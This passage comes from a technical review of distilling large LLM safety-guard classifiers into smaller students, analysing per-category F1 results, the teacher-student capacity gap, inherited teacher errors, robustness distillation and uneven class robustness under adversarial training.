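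| TextCNN | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |

Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT matches the larger guards on adversarial text. They don't claim that it beats them, because the intervals overlap. But two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. If the results are treated as independent, a lead over the teacher as large as DistilBERT's would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A paired test on the same prompts would be a better way to compare them.

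The bigger problem is that DistilBERT flags twice as many harmless prompts as its teacher. Over the whole test, DistilBERT catches 77.1% of harmful prompts, the teacher 73.6% and Qwen2.5 70.8%. Subtracting each model's false-positive rate leaves 66.8 points for DistilBERT, 68.8 for the teacher and 67.0 for Qwen2.5, so the three distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones about equally well.

Only Qwen2.5 has an advantage on false alarms, though the paper claims one for the small models generally. Qwen2.5 raised 23 false alarms against the actual teacher's 29, a difference well within chance. Its clear advantage is over Llama Guard 3 1B, which supplied only about 140 of the training labels.

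These results are weaker evidence about robustness than the name "stress set" suggests. Every model in the table scores higher on the stress prompts than on the AILuminate prompts, so the stress set as a whole is not harder. The stress prompts are also not disguised versions of the AILuminate prompts, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much disguising a prompt lowers a model's score.

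The paper's main omission is a table of stress-set results by category. DistilBERT's average on that set is 0.030 higher than the teacher's, but it could still score 0.30 lower than the teacher in one category if it scored 0.085 higher in each of the other six. Cruz Filho and colleagues saved every model's prediction for every prompt, so they could produce the table without running any model again.

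### What the category weights did

Cruz Filho and colleagues retrained TextCNN several times, changing one thing each time, to find out which parts of their method mattered. The table gives the results.

| Version | AILuminate F1 | Stress F1 | Self-harm F1 | Harmful prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.422 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| No category weights | 0.251 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 26.0% | 9.0% |
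| No corrections to the teacher's labels | 0.443 | 0.521 | 0.623 | 47.8% | 17.3% |
| Extra data licensed only for research | 0.427 | 0.528 | 0.645 | 50.0% | 19.3% |

Without the weights, F1 on self-harm, the rarest category, fell by 0.377. The average over all seven categories fell by 0.171, so the other six fell by an average of about 0.137, just over a third of the self-harm drop.

The unweighted student also flagged far fewer prompts of every kind. A lower threshold for self-harm might have recovered some of the loss, but the researchers did not try one. Weighting may matter less for DistilBERT and MiniLM, which are pretrained on general text and may need fewer examples of a rare harm.

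The other changes are too small to interpret. Leaving out the corrections raised self-harm F1 by 0.049, although they did not target self-harm, and the extra data raised it by not much more, 0.071. Each version was trained only once, and the standard version scores 0.422 here while TextCNN scores 0.451 in the main comparison. Retraining the same model could easily produce a difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

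### Bad category or inherited errors

Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that the taxonomy, not model size, limits performance in the weak categories. Their main example is harmful advice, where F1 is about 0.20 and recall about 14% on the whole test. The 8-billion-parameter teacher does as badly in this category as a 4-million-parameter network. Because such different models all do badly on it, they reason that the category itself is the most likely cause.

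The broad harmful-advice category extends AILuminate's specialized-advice hazard to harm delivered through advice of any kind, so a request for advice on laundering money could count as either harmful advice or an illicit act. The models' errors are consistent with this breadth. They mostly pass harmful-advice prompts as safe, and otherwise tend to label them as illicit acts.

The argument is weak because the small models learned from the large one. Suppose the teacher flagged only 14% of the harmful advice in the training data. The students would then learn to treat the other 86% as containing no harmful advice. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have a recall of 14%, whatever its size or architecture, and would miss most harmful advice, as these models do. We should expect the models to share this failure under either explanation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.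 The paper lists the teacher's blind spots as a limitation that carries over to every student, but does not apply this point to harmful advice.

Llama Guard 3 1B is only a weak check because it comes from the same developer as the 8B model and follows a similar policy. It scores 0.407 on harmful advice, almost the same as the 8B model's 0.416.

On hate and defamation, the 1B guard scores 0.634, against 0.513 for the 8B teacher and between 0.46 and 0.48 for the three students. Because the 1B guard does much better with the same category definition and test labels, the students seem to have inherited their low scores at least partly from the teacher. The 1B guard's tendency to flag prompts does not obviously explain its higher score, since DistilBERT has a similar false-positive rate and MiniLM's is much higher. But the students are also far smaller than the 1B guard, which could have lowered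 their scores too.

Student models can reproduce their teacher's labeling patterns. Llama Guard, the teacher, almost never assigned two categories to a training prompt, and Qwen2.5, the student, never assigned two to a test prompt.

For harmful advice, the definition and the teacher's labels are hard to separate for another reason. The training labels came from Llama Guard's own hazard codes, none of which covers the part of the category that the researchers added. Llama Guard would label advice on laundering money as a nonviolent crime, which becomes "illicit acts" in the researchers' scheme. The students had no examples from which to learn the broader definition, so their failure on it doesn't show that the category is impossible to learn.

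The AILuminate prompts give a rough idea of how the teacher would perform under the narrower definition, because all 76 advice prompts there should belong to the original hazard. The teacher's F1 of 0.416 on them implies a recall of at least 26%, so its recall on the harmful advice in the rest of the test must be below 14%. This fits the researchers' view that the extension causes trouble, although the gap could also arise because the other prompts come from different benchmarks. But an F1 of 0.416 is still poor, so narrowing the category would probably not be enough.

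Some of the misses may be due to the test labels. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate to judge a chatbot's replies, and its prompts serve only to elicit them. A question about the right dose of a medicine can be harmless even if a reply without a disclaimer would violate the standard. A guard may therefore be right to pass the question, but Cruz Filho and colleagues count this as a miss. Similar label disputes affect other benchmarks. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited disagreements with the labels in WildGuard's benchmark and traced some of them to borderline cases where WildGuard's taxonomy and thresholds differ from those of MLCommons and OpenAI.

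Several experiments could distinguish a badly defined category from inherited errors.

| Experiment | If the definition is at fault | If the students inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| Run an unrelated guard on the same prompts | It fails too | It does much better |
| Train the same student on human labels | It still fails | It does much better |
| Redefine the category and rescore the saved predictions | Scores rise | Scores stay low |

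Kang and colleagues already score unrelated guards on shared categories in *Poly-Guard* (2025). A guard that works from a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, would avoid much of the problem of differing taxonomies, because the tester could give it the category's exact definition. If it also failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the definition is at fault.

*Aegis2.0* (2025) also provides human labels for training. Its annotators marked 15,012 of 29,048 examples as unsafe by majority vote and chose harm categories. Some categories have fewer than 150 examples, so a category where a guard is weak might need more. The annotators would also have to use the same definition as the test. If they often disagreed about what counts as harmful advice, that would be evidence that the definition is at fault.

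Redefining the category is the easiest of the three experiments. Cruz Filho and colleagues propose limiting it to specialized advice and moving advice on committing an act to the category of that act. They could relabel the test prompts this way and rescore the existing predictions. Both causes most likely contribute, and the three experiments together would show how much each does.

### A student that checks its teacher's answers

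A student is less likely to inherit errors if its developers have correct labels and ignore the teacher where it is wrong. LR-Guard (October 2026) is trained this way. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu built its teacher, ARBITER, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). ARBITER writes one case for treating a prompt as safe and another for treating it as unsafe, then compares them to reach a verdict. This takes nearly ten seconds when it handles one prompt at a time.

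In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), the same researchers trained LR-Guard to reach a verdict in about half a second, without writing out its reasoning. LR-Guard learned to match ARBITER's internal representations of the two cases and of the comparison, and its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". It also learned from the dataset's labels. Where ARBITER disagreed with those labels, the researchers dropped its verdict and comparison from the training signal and cut the weight on the two cases to a quarter. They did not train a version without this filter, so its effect is unknown.

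The two guards were compared on WildGuard's test set. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, GPT-4 wrote the harmful prompts in that set for 13 subcategories of harm, and three annotators voted on whether each prompt was harmful. The comparison adds an "others" category, for a total of 14. The two guards have the same F1 score in nine categories, and the table gives their scores in the other five.

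| Category | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information about organizations | 90.11 | 92.47 |
| Mental health and over-reliance | 91.95 | 94.38 |
| Disinformation | 98.85 | 100.00 |
| Defamation and unethical acts | 100.00 | 98.90 |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 86.57 | 84.85 |

These scores are far higher than those of Cruz Filho and colleagues, partly because the task is easier. The guard only has to classify a prompt as unsafe, without identifying the category. Both guards were also trained on data from the same collection as the test.

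LR-Guard did worst on stereotypes and discrimination, where its teacher was also weakest, and it scored only slightly below the teacher there. If the category scores count only harmful prompts, the teacher caught 29 of 38 prompts and LR-Guard caught 28, or 58 and 56 of 76. Precision would then always be 100%, because there would be no harmless prompts to flag, and F1 would be higher than recall for both guards. LR-Guard's F1 of 84.85 would mean a recall of only about 74%. The results come from a single training run, so a difference of one or two prompts is very weak evidence that LR-Guard is worse than its teacher in this category.

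Islam and colleagues also tested both guards on WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised requests. LR-Guard caught 96.7% of the harmful ones and ARBITER 96.2%, but LR-Guard's false-positive rate was also higher, at 9.1% against 7.6%. The researchers did not break these results down by harm category.

LR-Guard kept the performance of its teacher, ARBITER, in almost every category on ordinary test data, but the conditions were unusually favourable. It had correct labels to learn from, and it is built on the same 8-billion-parameter model as ARBITER. It is faster than ARBITER but no smaller, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much performance a student loses by having fewer parameters.

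## The capacity gap between teacher and student

Researchers use "capacity gap" for two claims. One is that a small student does worse than a larger student of the same teacher, which is unsurprising. The other is that switching to a more accurate teacher can make the same student worse. This is more troubling for guard developers, because a weaker guard could then be a better teacher than the best one available.

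Both effects appear in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which distilled two versions of BERT into students with three, four or six layers. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smaller teacher scored 86.7 and the larger one 88.3. The table gives the students' average scores.

| Student | Taught by BERT-base | Taught by BERT-large |
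|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| 4 layers | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| 3 layers | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Smaller students score lower with either teacher. The better teacher raises the six-layer student's score but slightly lowers the scores of the other two. With four other distillation methods, small students also scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower with the better teacher than with the weaker one.

Averages can hide larger changes on individual tests. With the better teacher, the four-layer student's average fell by only 0.2 points, but its score for recognising paraphrases fell from 88.6 to 87.5 and its score for rating sentence similarity rose from 87.2 to 88.1. Chance may explain some of this, but a stronger teacher could plausibly help a safety classifier in one harm category and hurt it in another.

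### More accurate teachers, slightly worse students

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from image classifiers. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small network, ResNet18, on ImageNet. Without a teacher, it misclassified 30.24% of the test images. With three teachers of increasing size, its error was 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%, so every teacher made it less accurate, and larger teachers did so more.

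Distillation had helped the student early in training and hurt it later, so Cho and Hariharan stopped it partway and let the student finish on the true labels alone. Every student trained this way beat the one trained without a teacher. Cho and Hariharan also tried ending the teachers' own training early, which made the teachers less accurate without changing their size. The table lists the teachers from least to most accurate.

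| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34, stopped early | 27.72% | 29.02% |
| ResNet50, stopped early | 27.01% | 29.05% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 29.35% |
| ResNet152, stopped early | 23.58% | 29.26% |
| ResNet152 | 21.69% | 29.45% |

The student's error rises almost steadily as the teachers get more accurate. It seems to matter little whether a teacher is accurate because it is large or because it trained for longer. For example, the ResNet50 that stopped training early and the fully trained ResNet34 have similar errors, and so do their students. If size alone caused the problem, stopping a large teacher early would not help.

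However, the students' errors differ by less than half a percentage point, and the paper reports no repeat runs for them. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are firmer because Cho and Hariharan trained each student five times. A student trained without a teacher had an average error of 8.75%. Training with a medium teacher lowered this to 7.68%, but a larger and more accurate teacher lowered it only to 8.03%. A difference that large between the two teachers' students would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The true difference may be smaller, since Cho and Hariharan chose the medium teacher because it had produced the best student.

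A teacher's accuracy doesn't fully determine its student's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide, shallow teacher with an error of 6.27% produced a student with an error of 7.61%. A deep, narrow teacher of similar size had nearly the same error, 6.52%, but its student's error was 8.32%.

### Whether the student fails to copy

Cho and Hariharan conclude that small students cannot mimic large teachers. They measured how often student and teacher labeled an image differently. For one student, disagreement on test images rose from 6.32% with the narrowest of four teachers to 7.01% with the widest, but disagreement on training images barely changed, from 1.70% to 1.69%. A second student showed a similar pattern, with only a slight rise on training images.

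The student copied every teacher's labels about equally well on the training images, but its imitation carried over less well to new images. If it simply lacked the capacity to represent a large teacher's judgements, it should have struggled on the training images too. Poor generalization is a somewhat different problem, and more training prompts might reduce it. However, the comparison checks only the top label, and the student may have matched the rest of the teacher's probabilities less closely.

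Their ImageNet measurements use the distillation loss, which does reflect the full probabilities. When distillation was stopped early, this loss rose from 2.23 to 2.66 on training images as the teachers got larger. With full distillation, it was highest for the smallest teacher. The loss also includes the teacher's own uncertainty, which differs between teachers, so it is a poor measure for comparing how closely students copy them.

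Language models provide clearer evidence. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the KL divergence between student and teacher, which excludes the teacher's own uncertainty, always grew as the teacher improved. Small students matched large teachers' confidence well where the students were confident, but underestimated it elsewhere. They suggest that the students had trouble learning unlikely outcomes. A guard could have the same trouble with rare harms, although an unlikely next word differs from a rare category.

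### Putting a mid-sized model in between

If the capacity gap is the problem, a developer could distill in two steps. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) proposed distilling the large teacher into a mid-sized model and then distilling that model into the student. The mid-sized model should be easier for the student to copy than the original teacher, and more accurate than a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

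Cho and Hariharan tested distillation through a mid-sized model on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit. The student's average error was 7.99% with the intermediate step and 8.03% when it learned directly from the large teacher. Its error was lowest, at 7.68%, when it learned from a mid-sized model trained without the large teacher. Distillation from the large teacher lowered the mid-sized model's own error from 5.34% to 4.80% but made it a worse teacher.

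Intermediate models gave more encouraging results in the BERT experiments. The four-layer student averaged 83.4 with BERT-base as its teacher and 83.2 with BERT-large, but adding an intermediate model between it and BERT-large raised its average to 84.0. The six-layer student, which had not done worse with the larger teacher, gained only 0.1 points, as the capacity account predicts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that intermediate models did not remove the capacity-gap effect for every student size.

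The researchers tried to fix this by enlarging the student. They gave it several alternative versions of part of each layer and had it use only one version for each token, which adds parameters but almost no computation. The three-layer student then scored 82.6 with BERT-base as its teacher and 83.1 with BERT-large, so the better teacher now produced the better student. This result supports the capacity explanation more strongly than the original correlation did, because the researchers changed the student's capacity and the effect reversed.

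Using an intermediate teacher to distill a guard model adds another risk. If that teacher rarely applies one label, as Llama Guard 3 1B did with self-harm, the student could fail to learn that category even if its average performance across categories improved.

### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with an upper bound on the student's error. In simplified form, it is:

Student's excess error ≤ ε_T + ε_G + estimation error

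The excess error is how much worse the student is than the function that assigns the true labels. The first term, ε_T, is the error from the teacher's inability to represent that function, and it falls as the teacher's capacity grows. The second, ε_G, reflects the student's difficulty in fitting the teacher, and it grows with the gap between them. Estimation error comes from limited training data, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out when they compare teachers.

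Suppose a medium teacher has ε_T = 6 and ε_G = 3, in percentage points. Replacing it with a larger teacher lowers ε_T to 4 but raises ε_G to 6. The bound rises from 9 to 10, because the student's added difficulty outweighs the teacher's improvement. With a larger student, ε_G might rise only to 4, and the bound would fall to 8.

The same bound covers both claims. Shrinking the student raises ε_G without changing ε_T, so the bound always gets worse. Improving the teacher moves the two terms in opposite directions, so its effect on the bound depends on which term changes more.

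This argument is a useful way to organise the problem but weak evidence that the explanation is right, because an upper bound can rise while the actual error falls. It also assumes that ε_G grows with the capacity gap, which is much of what needs explaining. It doesn't specify how fast either term changes, so it can't identify the best teacher in advance.

### Flatter probabilities from large teachers

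A more specific explanation is that larger teachers produce soft labels that distinguish less sharply between the wrong classes. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in image classifiers. Larger networks represent images of the same class as more alike and images of different classes as further apart. This raises the score for the true class or makes the scores for the wrong classes more similar, and after the softmax function, either change brings the wrong classes' probabilities closer together.

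For example, the fake-invoice request used earlier had logits of 6 for nonviolent crimes, 3 for privacy and 0 for self-harm. Suppose a larger guard raises only the first logit, to 10. At a temperature of 3, the soft labels are:

| Teacher | Nonviolent crimes | Privacy | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller guard | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Larger guard | 88.3% | 8.6% | 3.1% |

Both guards assign privacy a higher probability than the other wrong category, and by the same ratio. But the difference between the two probabilities shrinks from 15.5 percentage points to 5.4, so the student gets a weaker signal that the request resembles a privacy violation.

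Li and colleagues argue that large and small teachers broadly agree on which wrong classes are most similar to the true one, so a large teacher's outputs contain the useful information, but the differences between the wrong classes are too small. The agreement is only moderate in some of their tests. On a dataset of bird photographs, two teachers chose the same top three classes for 21.6% of training images and shared two of the three for another 56.4%. Li and colleagues propose widening the differences between the wrong classes, for example by using a different temperature for the true class than for the rest.

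Cho and Hariharan had already considered a related explanation, that accurate teachers' probabilities are too close to hard labels. They rejected it because raising the temperature from 4 to 20 did not help under full distillation. With early-stopped distillation, however, the higher temperature removed the larger teacher's disadvantage, as this explanation would predict. At a temperature of 4, the ResNet18 and ResNet50 teachers produced students with errors of 29.01% and 29.35%, but at 20 both students had an error of 29.00%. A difference this small could also have vanished by chance.

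Guards that classify text only as safe or unsafe cannot have this problem, because each text has only one wrong class. Students trained on hard labels cannot have it either. If a more accurate teacher still produced a worse student in either case, something else would have to be the cause.

### A scaling law that includes the effect

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one to 697 results from distilled language models. The models in the study had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Their formula is:

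L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss in predicting the next token, and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on ordinary text without a teacher. N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from the results.

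The student's loss therefore equals the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. A better teacher lowers the first part but raises the penalty, partly through L_T^(−c₀), which grows as L_T shrinks. The penalty also depends, through the expression in square brackets, on how the teacher's loss compares with L̃_S. This expression keeps the penalty small when the student is the stronger learner and allows it to grow when the teacher is stronger.

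Putting the published constants into the formula for a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion training tokens gives these results:

| Teacher's loss | Penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.8 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

When the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2, the penalty grows by about 0.17, so the student's loss still falls by about 0.03. When the teacher's loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0, the penalty grows by about 0.22, so the student's loss rises. With the best teacher in the table, the student's loss is higher than the 2.48 it would reach without a teacher.

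The predicted harm is small. The increase from 2.45 to 2.47 is within the formula's typical error of up to about 1%, and a teacher with a loss of 1.8 is probably better than any in the experiments. A developer gains much more from avoiding a very weak teacher than from choosing correctly between two good ones.

The formula does not include the teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small, heavily trained teacher should therefore produce as good a student as a large, lightly trained one with the same loss. They describe the capacity gap as a difference in learning ability, with a difference in size as a special case. The ImageNet results for teachers whose training was stopped early fit this description.

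### A simple case in which better teachers must do harm

Busbridge and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simplified mathematical model, where the task is to learn a target made up of many independent parts. The teacher can represent the first m parts and the student only the first n. Both have a limit on the overall size of their coefficients, the strengths they give to the parts.

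Suppose the target has four parts, each with a coefficient of 1, and the student can represent two of them. The size of a set of coefficients is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it is limited to 1.2 for both the teacher and the student. The error is the size of the difference between a model's coefficients and the target's.

| Parts the teacher represents | Strength it gives each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
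|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.52 |

Each part the teacher adds brings it closer to the target, but because of its limit, it must weaken the parts it already represents. The student cannot use the third and fourth parts, so it only copies weaker versions of the first two. If the student learned directly from the target, its error would stay at 1.43.

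A guard could behave similarly if a better teacher gained accuracy on subtle cases by weakening its signal on simple ones. However, the proof assumes that the teacher's own capacity is tightly limited, and a large guard may learn subtle cases without weakening the signal the student can use.

The scaling law is also a limited guide to guards because Busbridge and colleagues trained language models from scratch on English web text with soft labels, whereas most guard developers fine-tune an existing model and many use hard labels. The researchers expect their broad findings to hold when students train on teacher-written text, but they did not test this. They found that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token, a form of hard label, became overconfident.

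### Does the effect matter in practice?

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) questions how earlier researchers tested the capacity gap in reasoning models. In chain-of-thought distillation, the teacher writes out its reasoning and the student trains on that text. Some guards learn in a similar way from a teacher's written explanations.

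Kajitsuka and colleagues reran an earlier mathematics experiment and included the students' scores from before distillation. Most of the students scored lower after distillation than before. The original comparison between teachers had therefore mostly measured which one lowered its students' scores less.

The earlier experiment also kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the quality of their reasoning but removes a strong teacher's main practical advantage, its ability to supply correct answers to more problems, including harder ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues dropped this restriction and chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. They looked for tasks where the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes, but this advantage shrank or reversed in larger students.

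When the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, this pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation helped. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, it appeared in 2 of 10. The researchers conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate. That is a fair reading of the two comparisons together, but the pattern did appear in most tasks when the teachers differed in size.

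Chance could account for much of the apparent capacity gap, although Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise would tend to hide a gap rather than create a false one. Each task had only about 100 test examples, and the main results come from single runs. If the two models were equally good teachers, the weaker one would still come out ahead at the smallest student size in about half the tasks by luck, and a lucky lead usually shrinks in the next comparison. The pattern appeared in 10 of 21 cases. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity-gap pattern held across the seeds.

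They recommend choosing the stronger teacher when it is much better than the alternative. On the two tasks where the stronger teacher supplied at least 1.3 times as many correct examples, its advantage came mainly from those extra examples and largely disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. For a guard, a stronger teacher could similarly supply more correct labels in a difficult harm category, which could easily outweigh a small loss from the capacity gap.

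### Copying a teacher that is wrong

A student can also fail because it copies its teacher well. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study a mathematical model with three parties: the true task, a teacher that lacks one factor in that task, and a student. They track two errors:

- Imitation error: half the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's.
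- True error: half the average squared difference between the student's output and the correct one.

Hara and Hino prove that making the missing factor more important does not change the student's training or its imitation error, but the true error rises, and it rises faster when the task is more complex. A developer who watches only the imitation error would not see the problem.

They call this failure "teacher-miss" and distinguish it from failure caused by limited capacity. In a teacher-miss, the student copies the teacher closely and both are wrong, whereas a student with too little capacity fails to copy the teacher. A larger student would help only when capacity is the problem, and a better teacher would help mainly with teacher-misses.

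To distinguish a capacity gap in a guard from mistakes it learned from its teacher, a developer needs to measure error against both correct labels and the teacher's labels for each harm category. The failures on harmful advice that Llama Guard 3 8B shares with its students look more like the teacher's mistakes than a capacity gap, though a poorly defined category would produce the same pattern.

The mathematical model is deliberately extreme. Its student learns only from the teacher, which provides no information about the missing factor. A real guard's training data may include human labels, and its underlying language model may already have learned something about the harm that the teacher misses.

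### Robustness distillation and robust saturation

Most of the work above measures performance on ordinary inputs. Research on passing robustness from teacher to student has mainly used image classifiers. In these studies, an attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier mislabels the image.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum et al., 2019) found that a student can inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance to small adversarial changes in an image's pixels, even if it trains only on clean images. In the paper's stronger method, the student learns to give an altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean original. The result on clean images is encouraging for guards, because most developers distil them on ordinary prompts. But it may not carry over to attacks such as rewriting a harmful request as fiction, which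 are very different from small changes to pixels.

Later researchers found that the most robust teachers can produce less robust students than weaker teachers do. This effect is known as robust saturation, and the usual explanation is that the student lacks the capacity to copy such a complex teacher.

Newer work disputes that explanation, and robust saturation alone can't show whether it is correct. A very robust teacher may differ from a weaker one in training data, training method and confidence as well as size, and any of these could affect the student.

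Alternatively, the two models may have different weak points. Developers usually create the altered images by attacking the student. If those images don't fool the teacher, its labels for them may contain little information about how it handles attacks it finds difficult. The student would then learn less from the teacher, even with enough capacity to copy it perfectly. In that case, a larger student might not help, but altered images that challenge both models might.

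A fair test would compare teachers of the same size that differ only in how much robustness training they received. If the student's robustness still peaked with a moderately robust teacher, differences in teacher size could not be the cause. The more robust teachers might still have learned more complex functions, so the researcher would also need to repeat the test with a larger student. The result would support the capacity explanation only if the peak then moved towards the more robust teachers.

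### What the capacity account predicts for harm categories

Existing studies of guards provide little evidence about the second claim, that a stronger guard can be a worse teacher. Lee and colleagues, for example, distilled students of four sizes from a single teacher, so their results show only the effect of student size. Researchers would have to vary the teacher too to test the claim.

If the capacity gap explains the losses from distillation, they should be largest in the categories that are hardest for a small model to learn, even when every category has the same amount of training data. Defamation and intellectual property are plausible candidates because judging them can require factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. The best teacher should also differ between categories, so a small student might learn violence best from the strongest teacher but defamation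 best from a medium one. Enlarging the student should remove that difference.

Explanations other than a capacity gap predict different patterns. If scarce data causes the losses, they should be larger in categories with fewer training prompts and shrink when developers equalise the numbers. If a category is weak because of the teacher's own misses, the student should agree closely with the teacher in that category. If the threshold is badly placed, most of the loss should disappear when the guards are compared at the same false-positive rate.

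To separate these explanations, researchers could train small, medium and large teachers from one model family on the same human-labelled prompts. They would also train a second large teacher, stopping when it matched the medium teacher's accuracy. All four teachers would then label the same set of prompts, perhaps 2,000 harmful ones in each category plus a fixed set of harmless ones. Students of three sizes would learn from each teacher, and one more student of each size would learn from human labels alone. That makes 15 student guards, or 75 if the researchers train each one five times.

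The students trained on human labels are a control for whether distillation helps at all. They also show which categories are hard for small models, independently of any teacher. Without that measure, someone could call a category "hard" just because the distilled student failed in it, which would make the capacity account impossible to refute.

The researchers would test every student on plain and disguised versions of the same prompts, at matched false-positive rates. They could interpret the results in each category as follows:

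| Result in a category | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small students do worse under every teacher and with human labels | The category is hard for small models |
| Small students do worse as the teacher improves, but large ones do not | Capacity gap |
| Students agree with the teacher, and both miss the harm | Teacher-miss |
| The large teacher stopped early teaches better than the fully trained one | Something other than the teacher's size |

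Researchers should also repeat the comparison using only prompts that all the teachers labelled correctly. If the strongest teacher's advantage came from better labels, that advantage would shrink, and any harm from the capacity gap would be easier to see.

The main difficulty is that small differences take many test prompts to detect. If two students disagree on 15% of the harmful prompts in a category, researchers would need about 470 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in recall, and nearly 12,000 for a one-point difference. Most of the capacity-gap effects reported above are under one point on average, so a test of realistic size could detect a serious loss in one category but would probably miss effects that small.

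## Unequal robustness between classes in adversarial training

Robustness distillation usually starts from an adversarially trained teacher, so the student may inherit any differences in robustness between classes. On photographs, adversarial training protects some classes far better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. Researchers use "robust fairness" to mean how equal robustness is between classes such as cats and cars, not between groups of people.

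### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers its average loss after an attacker has altered each image to make that loss as high as possible:

min over f of the average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, x is an image, y is its true class and L is the loss. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and ε limits its size. Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs usually set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

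Finding the exact worst possible change is impractical for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD alters the image in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The classifier trains on the altered images, and then PGD attacks the updated classifier. Researchers also test trained classifiers with PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks.

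Because the objective is still an average, a classifier can reduce it by becoming much more robust on some classes while neglecting others.

### How uneven the robustness is

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of images in each class that each version classified correctly.

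| Class | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
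| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image in every class. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 65.7% for cars but only 17.3% for cats. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 23.5 percentage points for cats, compared with 4.3 for cars.

Classes that the ordinary network misclassified more often were mostly less robust after adversarial training. Across the ten classes, the correlation between the ordinary network's error on clean images and the adversarially trained network's error under attack is about 0.87. Deer are an exception, because the ordinary network classified them more accurately than dogs, but they were less robust than dogs after adversarial training.

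Chance cannot explain a gap of 48 points, because the margin of error with 1,000 test images per class is about 3 points at most. Small differences are less reliable, and the paper's figures for error on clean images of cats range from 32.8% to 34.8%.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network. Its accuracy under attack was 70.7% for cars and 22.8% for cats. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack was 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8. The disparity also appeared with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of each image instead of training on attacks.

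### A worked example with one threshold

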